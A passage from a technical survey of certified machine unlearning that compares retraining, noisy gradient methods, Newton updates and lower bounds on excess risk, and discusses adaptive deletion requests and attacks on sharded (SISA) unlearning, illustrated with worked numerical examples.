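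F(w) − F(ŵ′) ≤ ⟨∇F(ŵ′), w − ŵ′⟩ + (β/2)‖w − ŵ′‖².

The proof then treated the first term on the right as zero. It would be zero if ŵ′ minimised the population risk, but ŵ′ minimises only the average loss on a sample.

In the ten-person example, suppose again that the true mean is 0.5 and the retained mean is 0.425, and that noise moves the released value to 0.415. The squared term gives an increase in population risk of 0.00005. The actual increase is 0.0008, sixteen times as much, because the population risk already slopes upwards in that direction at the retained mean.

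Regehr and colleagues conclude that the missing term can dominate the claimed bound, so the original proposition did not establish its guarantee. They fix this by measuring the distance from the released model to the population minimiser w*, as in the analysis of retraining. This gives the retraining rate plus separate terms for the optimiser's error and the noise.

Allouah and colleagues have since corrected their own proof in a similar way. They say that only numerical constants in the proposition changed and that their results still hold, and they thank Regehr, Kamath, Lowy and Batiste Le Bars for pointing out the mistake. The two accounts are compatible because the dropped term is at most β times the product of two distances, from w* to ŵ′ and from ŵ′ to w. That product is at most half the sum of the squared distances, and the corrected bound already contains terms of that size.

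The corrected accuracy rate, 1/n + (m/n)² ignoring constants, only matches that of retraining, so any gain from the method must be in time.

### How much time the old model saves

Regehr and colleagues describe the gain as a logarithmic speed-up over retraining. The old model is closer to the target than an arbitrary starting point, so gradient descent needs fewer passes.

In the worked example, suppose that each pass halves the distance to the minimiser, which gradient descent guarantees when κ = 3, and that the noise adds 0.00001 to the risk, as much as the sampling error does. The noise can then have σ = 0.00045. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this can hide a gap of 2r only if r is at most 0.000046. An untrained model starts up to L/μ = 1 from the minimiser and would need 15 passes to get that close. The stability bound gives these figures for the old model.

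| Deletions m | Largest distance from old to new minimiser | Passes from the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 13 |

But an operator who retrains from scratch doesn't need such precision. The new model never depends on the deleted records, however early training stops, so ε = δ = 0 without noise. Stopping at a distance of 0.0045 adds the same 0.00001 to the risk and takes only 8 passes. By this count, unlearning 1,000 points takes slightly longer than retraining, and starting from the old model saves time only for requests of fewer than about 300 points. This threshold is lower for models with more parameters.

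### Noise at every step

An operator can also add noise during the descent. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, divide the data at random into batches of b points and cycle through them in a fixed order. Each step follows the batch's average gradient with step size η, adds Gaussian noise with variance 2ησ² per coordinate, and moves the parameters back into a ball of radius R if they have left it. To delete a record, the operator replaces it with another and runs the same training procedure for K more epochs (passes over the data).

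For a smooth, μ-strongly convex loss, a gradient step brings any two parameter vectors closer together by a factor of at least c = 1 − ημ. If two runs on the same data start at most Z apart, their difference therefore shrinks while fresh noise hides what is left. After K epochs, the Rényi divergence of order q is at most

(qZ²/(2ησ²)) · c^(2Kn/b).

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, c is 1, and the bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of steps.

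The advantage over retraining depends on a small Z. Earlier work on differential privacy had used the ball's diameter, 2R, but this would give unlearning no head start over a model trained from scratch. Chien and colleagues instead track how far one record can pull two training runs apart. The record appears in one batch per epoch, where it can add at most 2ηL/b to the distance, and every step shrinks the distance that has already built up. Summing over many epochs gives

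Z ≤ (2ηL/b) / (1 − c^(n/b)).

With 100,000 points, batches of 1,000, η = 0.01 and L = μ = R = 1, each epoch has 100 steps and shrinks distances to about 37% of their previous size. For a single deletion, Z is at most 0.000032, compared with a diameter of 2. Two runs that start 2 apart would need 11 more epochs to reach the same bound.

This speed requires noise in every model, including those released before anyone asks for deletion. More computation reduces the noise needed. With these settings, one more epoch per request divides the noise variance required for the same guarantee by about 7.5, but the operator must choose the noise level before training. Like differentially private training, the method does meet Ginart and colleagues' stricter definition of unlearning.

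Smaller batches allow more steps per epoch, which speeds up forgetting. They also give each record more weight in its batch, which increases Z, and very small batches can make training unstable. In experiments, Chien and colleagues reached similar accuracy to the leading gradient-based unlearning methods under the same privacy constraint, using 2% of the gradient computations with small batches and 10% with the full dataset at each step. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the full-dataset version and extends the approach to non-convex losses.

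### When unlearning cannot be faster than retraining

If an unlearning algorithm is slow, a faster one may exist, so a general answer has to cover every possible method. *When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) defines the unlearning complexity ratio as the number of gradients needed to unlearn divided by the number needed to retrain to the same excess risk. Each count is for the best algorithm on the hardest loss. Each gradient uses one randomly drawn example, and the losses are strongly convex and Lipschitz but need not be smooth. The unlearning algorithm starts at the exact minimiser for the full data and can draw only retained examples.

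The algorithm behind their upper bound adds the noise first. It perturbs the old minimiser with standard deviation

(m/n) · (L/μ) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

in each coordinate, then runs stochastic gradient descent on the retained data and returns an average that gives later steps more weight. The initial noise hides the influence of the deleted records. The later steps use only retained data, so they cannot weaken the guarantee.

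Van Waerebeke and colleagues find three regimes, depending on the target risk, the strictness of the guarantee and the share of the data to delete.

- **Trivial:** the target risk is high enough that noise alone suffices, with no further training.
- **Efficient:** unlearning takes fewer gradients than retraining. The bound on the ratio scales with (m/n)², so halving the number of deletions cuts it to a quarter.
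- **Inefficient:** no algorithm of this kind can do asymptotically better than retraining.

In the worked example, noise alone adds about 0.117 to the risk. A model with every parameter at zero has an excess risk of at most L²/(8μ), or 0.125, so the trivial regime covers almost no useful targets. The noise vector has a typical length of 0.48, and the zero model is at most 0.5 from the minimiser in this setting, so after the noise the old model is hardly a better starting point than the zero model. With 100 deletions, the noise vector is ten times shorter and adds only about 0.0012 to the risk.

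The result for the inefficient regime gives the first lower bound on the time unlearning takes, which settles a question that Allouah and colleagues had left open. The bound does not apply to algorithms that use the deleted records, such as the exact update for a mean or the Newton step. Van Waerebeke and colleagues acknowledge that access to the deleted data might allow faster methods, and *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) studies that case.

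## The lowest excess risk any unlearning method can reach

Limits on running time leave open how accurate an unlearned model could be if the operator had unlimited time. Regehr and colleagues answer this for Lipschitz, smooth, strongly convex losses. They let the unlearning algorithm keep the whole training set, read the deleted records and compute for as long as it needs, so their limit also covers every method with less storage or time. With the loss constants set to 1, the lowest worst-case excess population risk is of order

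1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is the sampling error, and the second is the retraining penalty, (m/n)², times a factor that shrinks only when ε is large relative to the number of parameters d. In the worked example (100,000 points, 1,000 deletions, 100 parameters, ε = 1), this factor is 0.98, so the lowest possible penalty is 0.000098, compared with 0.0001 for retraining.

The best known algorithm for general losses has an excess risk that is larger than the lower bound by a factor of the condition number κ. When the task is to estimate the mean of points in a unit ball, the best known excess risk matches the lower bound up to a numerical constant factor.

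### Two balls around two solutions

Regehr and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses at random between ignoring a deletion request and retraining the model without the deleted data. Ignoring the request keeps all of the original model's accuracy but gives no guarantee, while retraining gives a perfect guarantee with the full loss of accuracy.

1. It computes approximate minimisers for the full data and for the retained data. The second computation starts from a fixed point, so its result depends only on the retained data.
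2. It sets r = 2Lm/(μ(n − m)) + 2L/(μ√n). The first part is the stability bound, and the second allows for the approximation. The two solutions can be at most r apart.
3. With probability 1 − p, it draws a point uniformly from a small ball of radius τ around the full-data solution.
4. With probability p, it draws a point uniformly from a wide ball of radius τ + r around the retained-data solution.
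5. If the point lies outside the allowed parameter region, it moves the point to the nearest allowed one.

The reference run follows the same steps with nothing to delete, so both of its balls are centred on the retained-data solution. It usually returns a point close to that solution, but occasionally it draws from the wide ball. The wide ball is just large enough to contain the small ball around any full-data solution that m deletions could have turned into the retained-data solution. A released model near the full-data solution could therefore also have come from the reference run, though with lower probability.

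To verify the guarantee, one compares the densities of the two runs. Both use the same wide ball equally often, so the densities differ only inside the small balls. At a point in the reference run's small ball but not in the other, the reference density exceeds the unlearning density by a factor of

1 + (1/p − 1) · ((τ + r)/τ)^d.

The last factor is the ratio of the two volumes. Choosing

p = 1 / [(e^ε − 1) · (τ/(τ + r))^d + 1]

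makes the whole expression equal to e^ε. In the other small ball the ratio is e^(−ε), so the guarantee holds with δ = 0.

In the ten-person example, r is 0.2, the most that two deletions can move the mean. At ε = 5, the algorithm uses τ = 0.076 and p = 0.024. After the answers 0.9 and 0.7 are deleted, it returns a number within 0.076 of the old mean, 0.5, in 97.6% of runs. In the other 2.4%, it returns a number within 0.276 of the new mean, 0.425. If the true mean is 0.5, the expected excess population risk is about 0.0013, compared with 0.0028 for the exact update.

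This gain uses nearly all of the allowance. If the two departures had moved the mean by the full 0.2, the short intervals around the old and new means would not overlap, and an observer who knew both means could tell unlearning from the reference run about 99% of the time. That is close to the maximum that ε = 5 permits.

### Where the d + 2 comes from

A smaller τ keeps the released model closer to the full-data solution, but it also concentrates the usual outcomes in a smaller volume, so p must increase to keep the density ratio at e^ε. When ε is large enough for the small ball to be useful, p is at most of order e^(−ε) · (2r/τ)^d.

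The usual outcomes add a squared error of at most τ², and the rare ones add about p·r² on average. Setting τ = 2r·e^(−ε/(d+2)) makes both terms of order r²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)). Since r² is of order (m/n)² + 1/n, this gives the stated rate.

The algorithm needs the full dataset and saves no computing time, because fitting the retained data from a fixed starting point amounts to retraining. At small ε, it is also less accurate than retraining. In the worked example, the algorithm caps τ at r, and p is so close to 1 that it practically never uses the small ball. It draws from a ball of radius 2r, or 0.053, around the retrained solution. For a mean, that noise adds about 0.0014 to the excess risk, more than ten times the 0.0001 penalty in the rate, which omits numerical constants. With 100 parameters, the algorithm is more likely to draw from the small ball than the large one only once ε exceeds about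 69. Below that, retraining is the better choice for an operator with the full data.

### Why no method can do better

The earlier argument with two biased coins showed that deletions can make two distributions leave the same retained data, so the same reference run has to be used for both. This puts a lower limit on excess risk, which an (ε, δ) guarantee shrinks by a factor of about e^(−ε). With more parameters, an adversary can make many distributions leave the same retained data, and the limit shrinks much more slowly as ε grows. Regehr and colleagues use this to prove their lower bound, as the following calculation shows with the numbers from the worked example.

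Suppose 99.8% of the population are zero vectors and the other 0.2% all equal some vector v, whose length is between ½ and 1. The mean of the population is then 0.002v. A sample of 100,000 points contains about 200 copies of v. An adversary who must delete 1,000 points can remove all of these copies and make the remaining deletions from the zero vectors. The chance that a sample contains more than 1,000 copies of v, too many to remove, is below 2^(−1000).

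After the deletion, the dataset is 99,000 zeros, whatever v was. The reference run on those zeros therefore has the same output distribution for every v, and the guarantee requires the unlearned model's distribution to be close to it. But an accurate method has to return something close to 0.002v, which it can do because it still has the deleted points. Its output must therefore change with v while remaining statistically close to one fixed distribution.

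A packing argument quantifies this conflict. Let α be the method's mean squared error, and draw a ball of radius 2√α around each target 0.002v. With probability at least ¾, the method's output lies in the ball for the true v. If √α is much smaller than m/n, one can choose many vectors v whose balls do not overlap. The number of such vectors grows like s^d, where s is the ratio of m/n to √α.

The reference run must land in each of these balls with probability at least e^(−ε) · (¾ − δ), apart from a negligible correction. But 99,000 zeros are also a typical sample from a population in which every point is zero. A good method should return something near zero for that population, and all the balls are at a distance of order m/n from zero. Each visit to a ball therefore adds a squared error of order (m/n)². Adding up the balls gives, without constants,

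α ≥ s^d · e^(−ε) · (m/n)².

Dividing by α turns this into s^(d+2) ≤ e^ε, and solving for α gives α ≥ (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The proof establishes the order of the penalty but gives only a weak bound on its size. Its explicit constant is about one ten-millionth, so in the worked example it guarantees a penalty of only about 10^(−11), far below the sampling error. At ε = 1, the two-coin argument guarantees a much larger penalty, about 9% of (m/n)² for the loss (w − z)² and negligible δ. The packing argument matters most when ε is large, because the factor e^(−ε) then makes the two-coin limit too small to be useful.

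### What a larger ε or δ can gain

The table gives the share of the retraining penalty that remains at the best possible rate, ignoring constants. The second column repeats the limit on an observer who starts from even odds, assuming δ is negligible.

| ε | Highest success rate of an observer | 10 parameters | 100 parameters | 1,000,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 85% | 98% | Practically 100% |
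| 5 | 99.3% | 43% | 91% | Practically 100% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 19% | 82% | Practically 100% |
| 50 | Practically 100% | 0.024% | 38% | Practically 100% |

Retraining's excess risk therefore has the best possible order until ε is comparable to d, the number of parameters. Halving the penalty requires an ε of about 35 for a model with 100 parameters and about 347,000 for one with a million. For models of any size, an unlearning method with a meaningful guarantee can barely beat retraining on worst-case accuracy.

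Allowing δ above zero does not change this. The lower bound holds for every δ up to 1/5, and the algorithm that nearly matches it has δ = 0. In differentially private training, however, a positive δ can greatly lower the penalty. In the worked example, the penalty is of order 1 with δ = 0 but of order 0.115 with δ = 0.00001, and the gap widens as d grows. This is because a positive δ can reduce the noise that private training relies on, while retraining needs no noise. A positive δ still helps particular unlearning methods that add noise, including the Newton step.

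Regehr and colleagues describe the improvement for large ε as exponential, which is correct for the penalty. With 10 parameters and ε = 50, the penalty falls by a factor of about 4,000. But at this setting the algorithm uses the wide ball only about once in three million runs. In all other runs it returns a point within 0.031r of the full-data solution, so the deletion request has almost no effect. An observer who knows both solutions can tell the two runs apart almost every time, unless the deletion barely moved the minimiser. Unlike with Gaussian noise, the protection here is no better than the large ε suggests.

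Total risk also improves by much less than a factor of 4,000. With 100,000 points and 1,000 deletions, retraining has a total risk of 0.00011, of which 0.00001 is sampling error that no unlearning method can remove, so the best possible improvement is elevenfold. Differentially private training with δ = 0 achieves most of that improvement at the same d and ε, because its penalty of (dm/(εn))² is only 0.000004. An operator willing to accept ε = 50 for a ten-parameter model could train it privately once, never update it after deletions, and have a total risk of about 0.000014.

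If m is well below √n, even these gains disappear, because sampling error dominates the total.

### Whether the reference run must be accurate

The exponent depends on how accuracy is measured. Sekhari et al. and Allouah et al. average the risk of the model that the operator releases after deletions from a sample of n points. This measure does not cover how the same procedure would perform on a smaller sample that never contained the deleted records. Regehr et al. require good performance in that case too, for every sample size from n − m to n.

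Without the extra requirement, a slightly better rate is possible, and the factor becomes e^(−2ε/d) for d of at least 2. The algorithm that reaches this rate identifies a reference run by checking for fewer than n data points and no request. In a reference run, it always draws from the wide ball. When there is a real request, it usually returns a model near the full-data solution. Because the reference run spreads its probability over the whole wide ball, a model near the full-data solution is weaker evidence that there was a real request.

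The lower bound changes because the reference run no longer has to stay near zero when all its data are zeros. The only remaining limit is that its probabilities for the separate balls sum to at most 1, which gives s^d ≤ e^ε instead of s^(d+2) ≤ e^ε.

Regehr and colleagues reject this measure because the resulting behaviour "goes against the spirit of machine unlearning". The operator makes the released model resemble the reference run partly by making the reference run worse. Someone who followed the same procedure with only the retained data would get a deliberately noisy model.

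The objection is reasonable, but a person who asked for deletion might still be troubled under the stronger measure, because at large ε the two-ball algorithm also leaves the released model close to the full-data solution. This is a weakness of the guarantee, and no accuracy requirement on the reference run can fix it. At small ε, the choice of measure hardly matters. In the worked example, the factor is 0.980 under the weaker measure and 0.981 under the stronger one, so retraining has the best possible order under both.

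### Limits for methods that cannot use all the data

A lower bound on excess risk for methods that can store all the training data may be too low for methods that store less. The hardest case is unlearning without the retained data, where the algorithm has only the trained model and the deletion set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that such methods cannot in general achieve both a small ε and useful accuracy.

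Its proof also uses packing, but the ambiguity is the reverse of the one above. Several datasets produce the same or nearly the same trained model, and the same points are deleted from each, yet retraining would give clearly different results. The earlier median example illustrates this. The datasets 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 both have a median of 5, but after the 9 is deleted, the lower middle value is 4 for the first and 3 for the second. An algorithm that receives only the trained model, 5, and the deleted point, 9, cannot determine which of these values retraining would give.

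This limit depends on the learning algorithm. If two datasets have the same size and mean, removing the same points from both leaves their means equal, so the mean can be updated exactly without the retained data.

*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) considers methods that have the original estimate, the deleted data and a limited number, n_r, of retained points. These methods estimate the parameters that describe the retained data, rather than minimising risk on the original population. The unavoidable extra error is proportional to both √(d/n_r) and the difference between the parameters of the deleted and retained data. A method therefore needs few retained points when the deleted records resemble the rest, and more when they are unusual.

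### Choosing an option instead of fitting parameters

The case for exact removal also holds when the output is a decision. In a multi-armed bandit, a decision-maker picks one of several options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In the offline version, the decision-maker has only a log of past choices and their rewards. Accuracy is measured by the shortfall, which is the best arm's average reward minus the chosen arm's.

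*Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bounds for unlearning in this setting. The learner scores each arm by its average reward in the log minus an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for arms with fewer records, and picks the arm with the highest score. When someone deletes records, the operator can subtract them and recompute the score, which is exact unlearning and needs only stored counts and averages. The operator can instead keep the old score and add Gaussian noise.

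Suppose an arm has n₀ records and m of them must go. For δ up to about 0.076, no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of

e^(−ε) / √(n₀ − m).

The proof compares two problems. One arm has an average reward of ½ in both. The other has ½ + Δ in one problem and ½ − Δ in the other. If Δ is of order 1/√(n₀ − m), the remaining records are too few to show reliably which problem is the real one, so a reference run will often choose the wrong arm in at least one of them. Under the guarantee, the unlearned decision must then be wrong at least e^(−ε) times as often, up to a correction for δ.

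Exact removal comes close to this limit at small ε. If the best arm has at least n₀ − m records, exact removal has a shortfall of at most order √(ln(nK)/(n₀ − m)), where K is the number of arms, so the two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor. At large ε the bounds are far apart, because the proof of the lower bound compares only two problems, which weakens the bound by a factor of e^(−ε).

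Neither bound has a separate (m/n)² term. Ye and colleagues assume that deletion requests do not depend on the rewards, so the remaining records are a fair sample, as with random deletions from a training set. If people with high rewards were more likely to leave, exact removal would leave a biased average, and this analysis would not apply.

They also study logs in which past choices were random and the best arm was chosen with probability at least 1/C. For C of at least 2, the lower bound becomes e^(−ε) · √(C/(n − m)). If the best arm dominates the log, the operator does better with a simpler rule, returning the arm that appears most often in the retained records. This is again exact unlearning. In a simulation with 900 records, where the best arm was chosen with probability of about 77%, this rule had a shortfall of 0.0008, compared with 0.0120 for the score-based algorithm.

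That score-based algorithm adds noise only if the deleted records belong to the arm it had chosen and the guarantee is loose enough. Otherwise, it removes the records exactly. In one of the simulated settings, with 3,000 records spread evenly over five arms and 80 deletions from one of them, the theoretical threshold for adding noise corresponds to ε of about 15 at δ = 0.00001. At these sample sizes, the algorithm therefore uses exact removal for any strict guarantee. The classical rule that sets the noise holds only up to ε = 1. The reference run also receives the arm that the full data had favoured, so it is not a run on the retained data alone.

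### All the methods on one example

The table compares the methods' rates for smooth, strongly convex losses. It uses the worked example, again without numerical factors, and takes δ = 0.00001 where δ is positive. The totals include the sampling error.

| Method | Order of the unlearning penalty | Total excess risk | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training, δ = 0 | (dm/(εn))² | 1 | Only the model |
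| Differentially private training, δ > 0 | d·log(1/δ)·(m/(εn))² | 0.115 | Only the model |
| Newton step and noise, δ = 0 | (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.00021 | A d × d matrix |
| Newton step and noise, δ > 0 | (m/n)² + d·log(1/δ)·m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.00012 | A d × d matrix |
| Gradient descent and noise | (m/n)² + a noise term the operator sets | 0.00011 plus noise | The training data |
| Retraining from scratch | (m/n)² | 0.00011 | The training data |
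| Best possible rate | (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.000108 | The training data, in the known algorithm |

The last two rows differ by about 2%, which is far smaller than the constants the formulas omit. The large differences are between private training, which cannot use the deleted records, and methods that use them.

The Newton step comes within about 15% of the best possible rate while storing only 10,000 matrix entries, but this depends on the example's favourable constants. With a million parameters and the same settings, the Newton step's noise term alone would be about 0.115, while retraining and the best possible rate would stay at 0.00011. Regehr and colleagues leave open what the best rate is under explicit limits on storage or computation, and whether any algorithm can reach the best possible rate without a full pass over the data.

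## Long and adaptive sequences of deletion requests

The bounds so far are for a single deletion request. A real service receives requests for as long as it runs, and after the first request, the unlearning algorithm starts from a model it has already changed. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning does not cover this case, because it assumes the model comes straight from the learning algorithm. Errors may build up across updates. People may also request deletion because of something an earlier model revealed.

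### Adding up the guarantees

The simplest approach is to add up the guarantees. Huang and Canonne prove that if an algorithm has an (ε, δ) guarantee for one request, then after k requests the final model has a guarantee of kε, with

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

in place of δ. The algorithm must use no side information and must leave the model unchanged when a request is empty. The requests must not overlap, and together they may contain at most m points, the number the original guarantee covers.

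Suppose a model must unlearn one set of records, U₁, and then another, U₂. After the first update, the model is (ε, δ)-close to one trained without U₁. The second update uses only the current model and U₂, so applying it to both models cannot make them easier to tell apart. By the guarantee for U₂, applying it to the model trained without U₁ gives a model close to one trained without either set. Each further request adds another ε to the total. Ten requests at ε = 0.1 give a total of 1, but fifty give 5, which is almost no protection.

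The theorem does not cover the Newton method, which stores a matrix and adds noise even after an empty request. Differentially private training that never updates the model does not need the theorem.

The jackknife method of Suriyakumar and Wilson also becomes less accurate over a long series of requests, because the noise it adds for each new deletion grows with the number of earlier ones.

### Repeated descent with a bounded error

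*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) showed how to stop this growth for smooth, strongly convex losses. For each request to add or delete one record, its algorithm takes K more gradient steps and adds noise to the parameters before publishing them, but starts the next update from the noiseless parameters.

Each step shrinks the distance to the minimiser by a factor of at least c = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). If the dataset never falls below half its original size, one request moves the minimiser by at most 4L/(μn). So if e is the distance to the minimiser before a request, the distance afterwards is at most

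c^K · (e + 4L/(μn)).

Old errors shrink with every update, so they never add up to more than

(4L/(μn)) · c^K/(1 − c^K).

The noise only has to hide a gap of this order, and the excess empirical risk is at most of order

(βL²/μ²) · (d·log(1/δ)/(ε²n²)) · (c^K/(1 − c^K))²,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of past requests does not appear in this bound. With κ = 3 and the other values from the worked example (100,000 points, 100 parameters, ε = 1), one step per request adds about 0.00002 to the risk, and five steps add about 0.00000002. This is as true of the millionth request as of the first, provided that new records replace enough of the deleted ones.

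These figures are for empirical risk. If an adversary chooses the deletions, population risk can still rise with the total number deleted, as it does under retraining.

The operator must keep the noiseless parameters secret, since they do not satisfy the guarantee themselves. Neel and colleagues also analyse a version that saves only the published, noisy model. Each update then starts further from the minimiser and has to undo the previous noise. In the same example, an update takes about 12 steps for the first request and 13 for the millionth, because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of requests. They found no useful version without a secret state for losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

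They add that their noise protects people even from an observer who compares the models before and after a deletion. This holds only if the noise is large enough to hide the deletion's whole effect. With five steps per request, the noise hides a gap of about 0.0000026, but a single deletion can move the minimiser by up to 0.00002. More computation makes the model more accurate but weakens this extra protection.

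A faster version for models with many parameters draws a random sample of the data, splits it into parts, trains a model on each part and publishes the average of these models with noise added. Each deletion affects only a few parts, but the proof assumes that requests do not depend on how the data were split. The simpler algorithm works for any requests because it draws fresh noise after each one.

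### Requests that depend on earlier models

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, showed that this assumption matters. For example, security researchers might publish an attack that identifies people in the training data, and those people might then ask for their data to be deleted. Such requests are adaptive, meaning they depend on what the operator has already released.

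The main example is SISA, which splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. When someone requests deletion, the operator retrains only the models whose shards contained that person's data. If the requests are fixed in advance, the resulting models have exactly the same distribution as they would after full retraining.

Suppose the data consist of 3,000 examples, each included twice, and the operator splits the 6,000 records randomly into three shards. Each shard's model memorises the labels in its own shard and gives a dummy answer to everything else. The models' majority vote is right only if an example's two copies are in different shards, which happens for about 2,000 examples. An attacker who sees the predictions asks to delete exactly those examples. Both copies of each remaining example share a shard, so the updated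 system gets all of the roughly 1,000 that remain wrong. Full retraining would redraw the shards and get about 667 right. An observer can therefore distinguish the updated system from a retrained one almost every time, so the system can't satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee with useful values.

Gupta and colleagues then tested a similar attack on image classifiers. They guessed that each training image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the correct label, and they deleted the images that seemed to be in the first half of the shards. Under full retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others half the time, but for ordinary SISA the frequency differed clearly from half on all three datasets. Adding modest noise during training stopped the attack with a small loss of accuracy, though a different attack might still have worked.

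Gupta and colleagues' fix uses differential privacy to hide the random split rather than the data. If everything the operator publishes is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private with respect to the k random draws that create the shards, the requests can carry little information about the split. When δ₀ is negligible, the guarantee for fixed requests still holds for adaptive ones, with an extra ε of order ε₀²k and an extra δ of order e^(−ε₀²k/2). Making the extra δ smaller therefore makes the extra ε larger. An extra δ of 0.00001 requires ε₀²k to be about 23, so the extra ε is also of order 23. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem will not give useful values in most realistic settings. Every prediction also uses up part of the privacy budget, and the operator must retrain once the budget runs out.

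Methods that draw their noise only after a request arrives do not need this repair. Gupta and colleagues include Sekhari and colleagues' Newton method and Guo and colleagues' method in this group. But Guo and colleagues' method draws its noise during training, and the first released model can reveal that noise to someone who knows the data, so later requests could depend on it.

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) gives another sufficient condition, an adaptive form of history independence. A system is history-independent if its state depends on its current contents and not on the changes that led to them.

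### When retraining itself reveals a deleted record

Gupta and colleagues still treat full retraining as the standard. In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) argue that even retraining can expose a deleted record if requests are adaptive.

In their example, the model is the sum of the records. The data are either −2, −1 and 2, with sum −1, or −2, 1 and 2, with sum 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record requests deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive record does. The operator deletes these records and computes the new sum exactly. Only the 2 remains in the first case, and only the −2 in the second. Someone who knows how people react, but has seen neither the first sum nor the requests, can tell from the new sum whether the deleted records included −1 or 1.

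Chourasia and Shah extend this to longer sequences. They construct an exact unlearning algorithm (ε = δ = 0) and show that it is vulnerable to an attacker who designs the earlier requests. The attacker can use a single later release to identify a record deleted at step 10 with at least 99.2% probability.

The attack works only if other people react in a way the attacker can predict. It still exposes the person who asked for deletion, although a defender of the usual definition could argue that the leak comes from those other people's decisions, which an operator cannot undo.

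A separate objection applies even when requests are fixed in advance. An (ε, δ) guarantee limits what one release reveals, but a secret state can influence every later release. For example, a system could keep a deleted yes-or-no answer and attach to each new model a randomised copy that is correct 52.5% of the time. Each release would satisfy ε = 0.1, but the majority of 10,000 copies would almost certainly be right. Chourasia and Shah therefore distrust all methods with a secret state, including Neel and colleagues'. This seems too strict for strongly convex losses and fixed requests. Each update in Neel and colleagues' algorithm shrinks the deleted record's remaining influence by a factor of c^K, so the total that all later releases reveal stays bounded.

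Chourasia and Shah's own definition rules out secret states. It also allows the unlearned model to be compared with the output of any random procedure that never sees the deleted record or any request that record influenced, instead of with a retrained model. The Rényi divergence between the unlearned model and that output must be at most ε. A model that ignores the data entirely fails a comparison with retraining but passes this test, as Chourasia and Shah think it should.

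They prove that adaptive deletion requires privacy for the people who stay, because otherwise a released model could make other people's requests carry information about the deleted record. Conversely, suppose an algorithm meets the definition with ε₁ for fixed requests and gives every retained record Rényi differential privacy with ε₂. If the requests depend on p earlier releases, it meets the definition with

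ε₁ + p·ε₂.

Noisy gradient descent can provide both guarantees with an excess empirical risk of order qd/(ε₂n²), where q is the order of the divergence. This rate is the best possible for differentially private training. In the worked example, with q = 24 and a total ε of about 1 spread over 1,000 releases, the excess risk is roughly 0.00024. That is modest, but the risk grows in proportion to the number of releases that can influence requests.

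### Certifying each request separately

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, respond to these problems by narrowing the setting and changing the reference run. They allow no secret state and assume that requests do not depend on released models. Most earlier work compares the current model with one retrained without any of the deleted records, so the gap that must be hidden grows with every request. Benarroch and colleagues instead compare it with the model that the same sequence of updates would have produced if only the group currently being deleted had never been in the data. Earlier groups join and leave as they did in the real run.

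After each request, the algorithm takes K noisy gradient steps on the retained data. Every step shrinks distances by a factor of c, which is now 1 − 1/κ. If the current group has g records, the real and reference runs are at most

b = (gL/(μn)) · c^K

apart after these steps, however many requests came before.

Noise from earlier updates is still in the model and can hide part of this gap. Let P be the variance that remains from the old noise, Q the variance of the new noise, and x the part of the gap that the old noise hides. The guarantee holds if

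x²/P + (b − x)²/Q ≤ τ², where τ = √(2 ln(1/δ) + 2ε) − √(2 ln(1/δ)).

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, τ is about 0.2. When the algorithm can make full use of the old noise, it adds only enough new noise to bring the total variance to b²/τ². Sometimes it must add more, because noise from an early step can hide only the influence the group had had by that step.

If no group has more than g records and all requests have the same ε and δ, the excess empirical risk levels off in the long run at no more than

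(βL²/(2μ²)) · c^(2K)/(1 − c^K) · [(g/n)²/(1 − c^K) + d·(g/(τn))²].

Here the average loss includes a fixed penalty that keeps it strongly convex as data are deleted. The first term in the brackets comes from the minimiser moving, and the second comes from the noise. With groups of ten, κ = 3 and the other values from the worked example, the limit is about 0.00005 with one step per request and 0.0000007 with five steps.

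Population risk may not level off. If each person who flipped heads in the coin example independently left with a probability of 10%, the requests would satisfy the assumptions, but the retained data would become more and more biased.

Benarroch and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from 2,480 people, deleting 100 randomly chosen people one after another at ε = 0.5.

| Method | Gradient steps per request | Average accuracy |
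|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 200 | 88.3% (after the last request) |
| New method, 51 steps | 51 | 87.4% |
| New method, 5 steps | 5 | 81.0% |
| Private training, at most 34 records per person | 0 | 79.6% |
| Private training, all records | 0 | 76.6% |

If the method had not reused old noise, its accuracy with five steps would have been only 62.1%. In another test, with single-record deletions, Neel and colleagues' algorithm needed about 340 steps per request to match the accuracy that the new method reached with five. But this comparison favours the new method, because Neel and colleagues' guarantee covers all past deletions together, while the new method certifies each group separately and these certificates do not combine into a joint guarantee.

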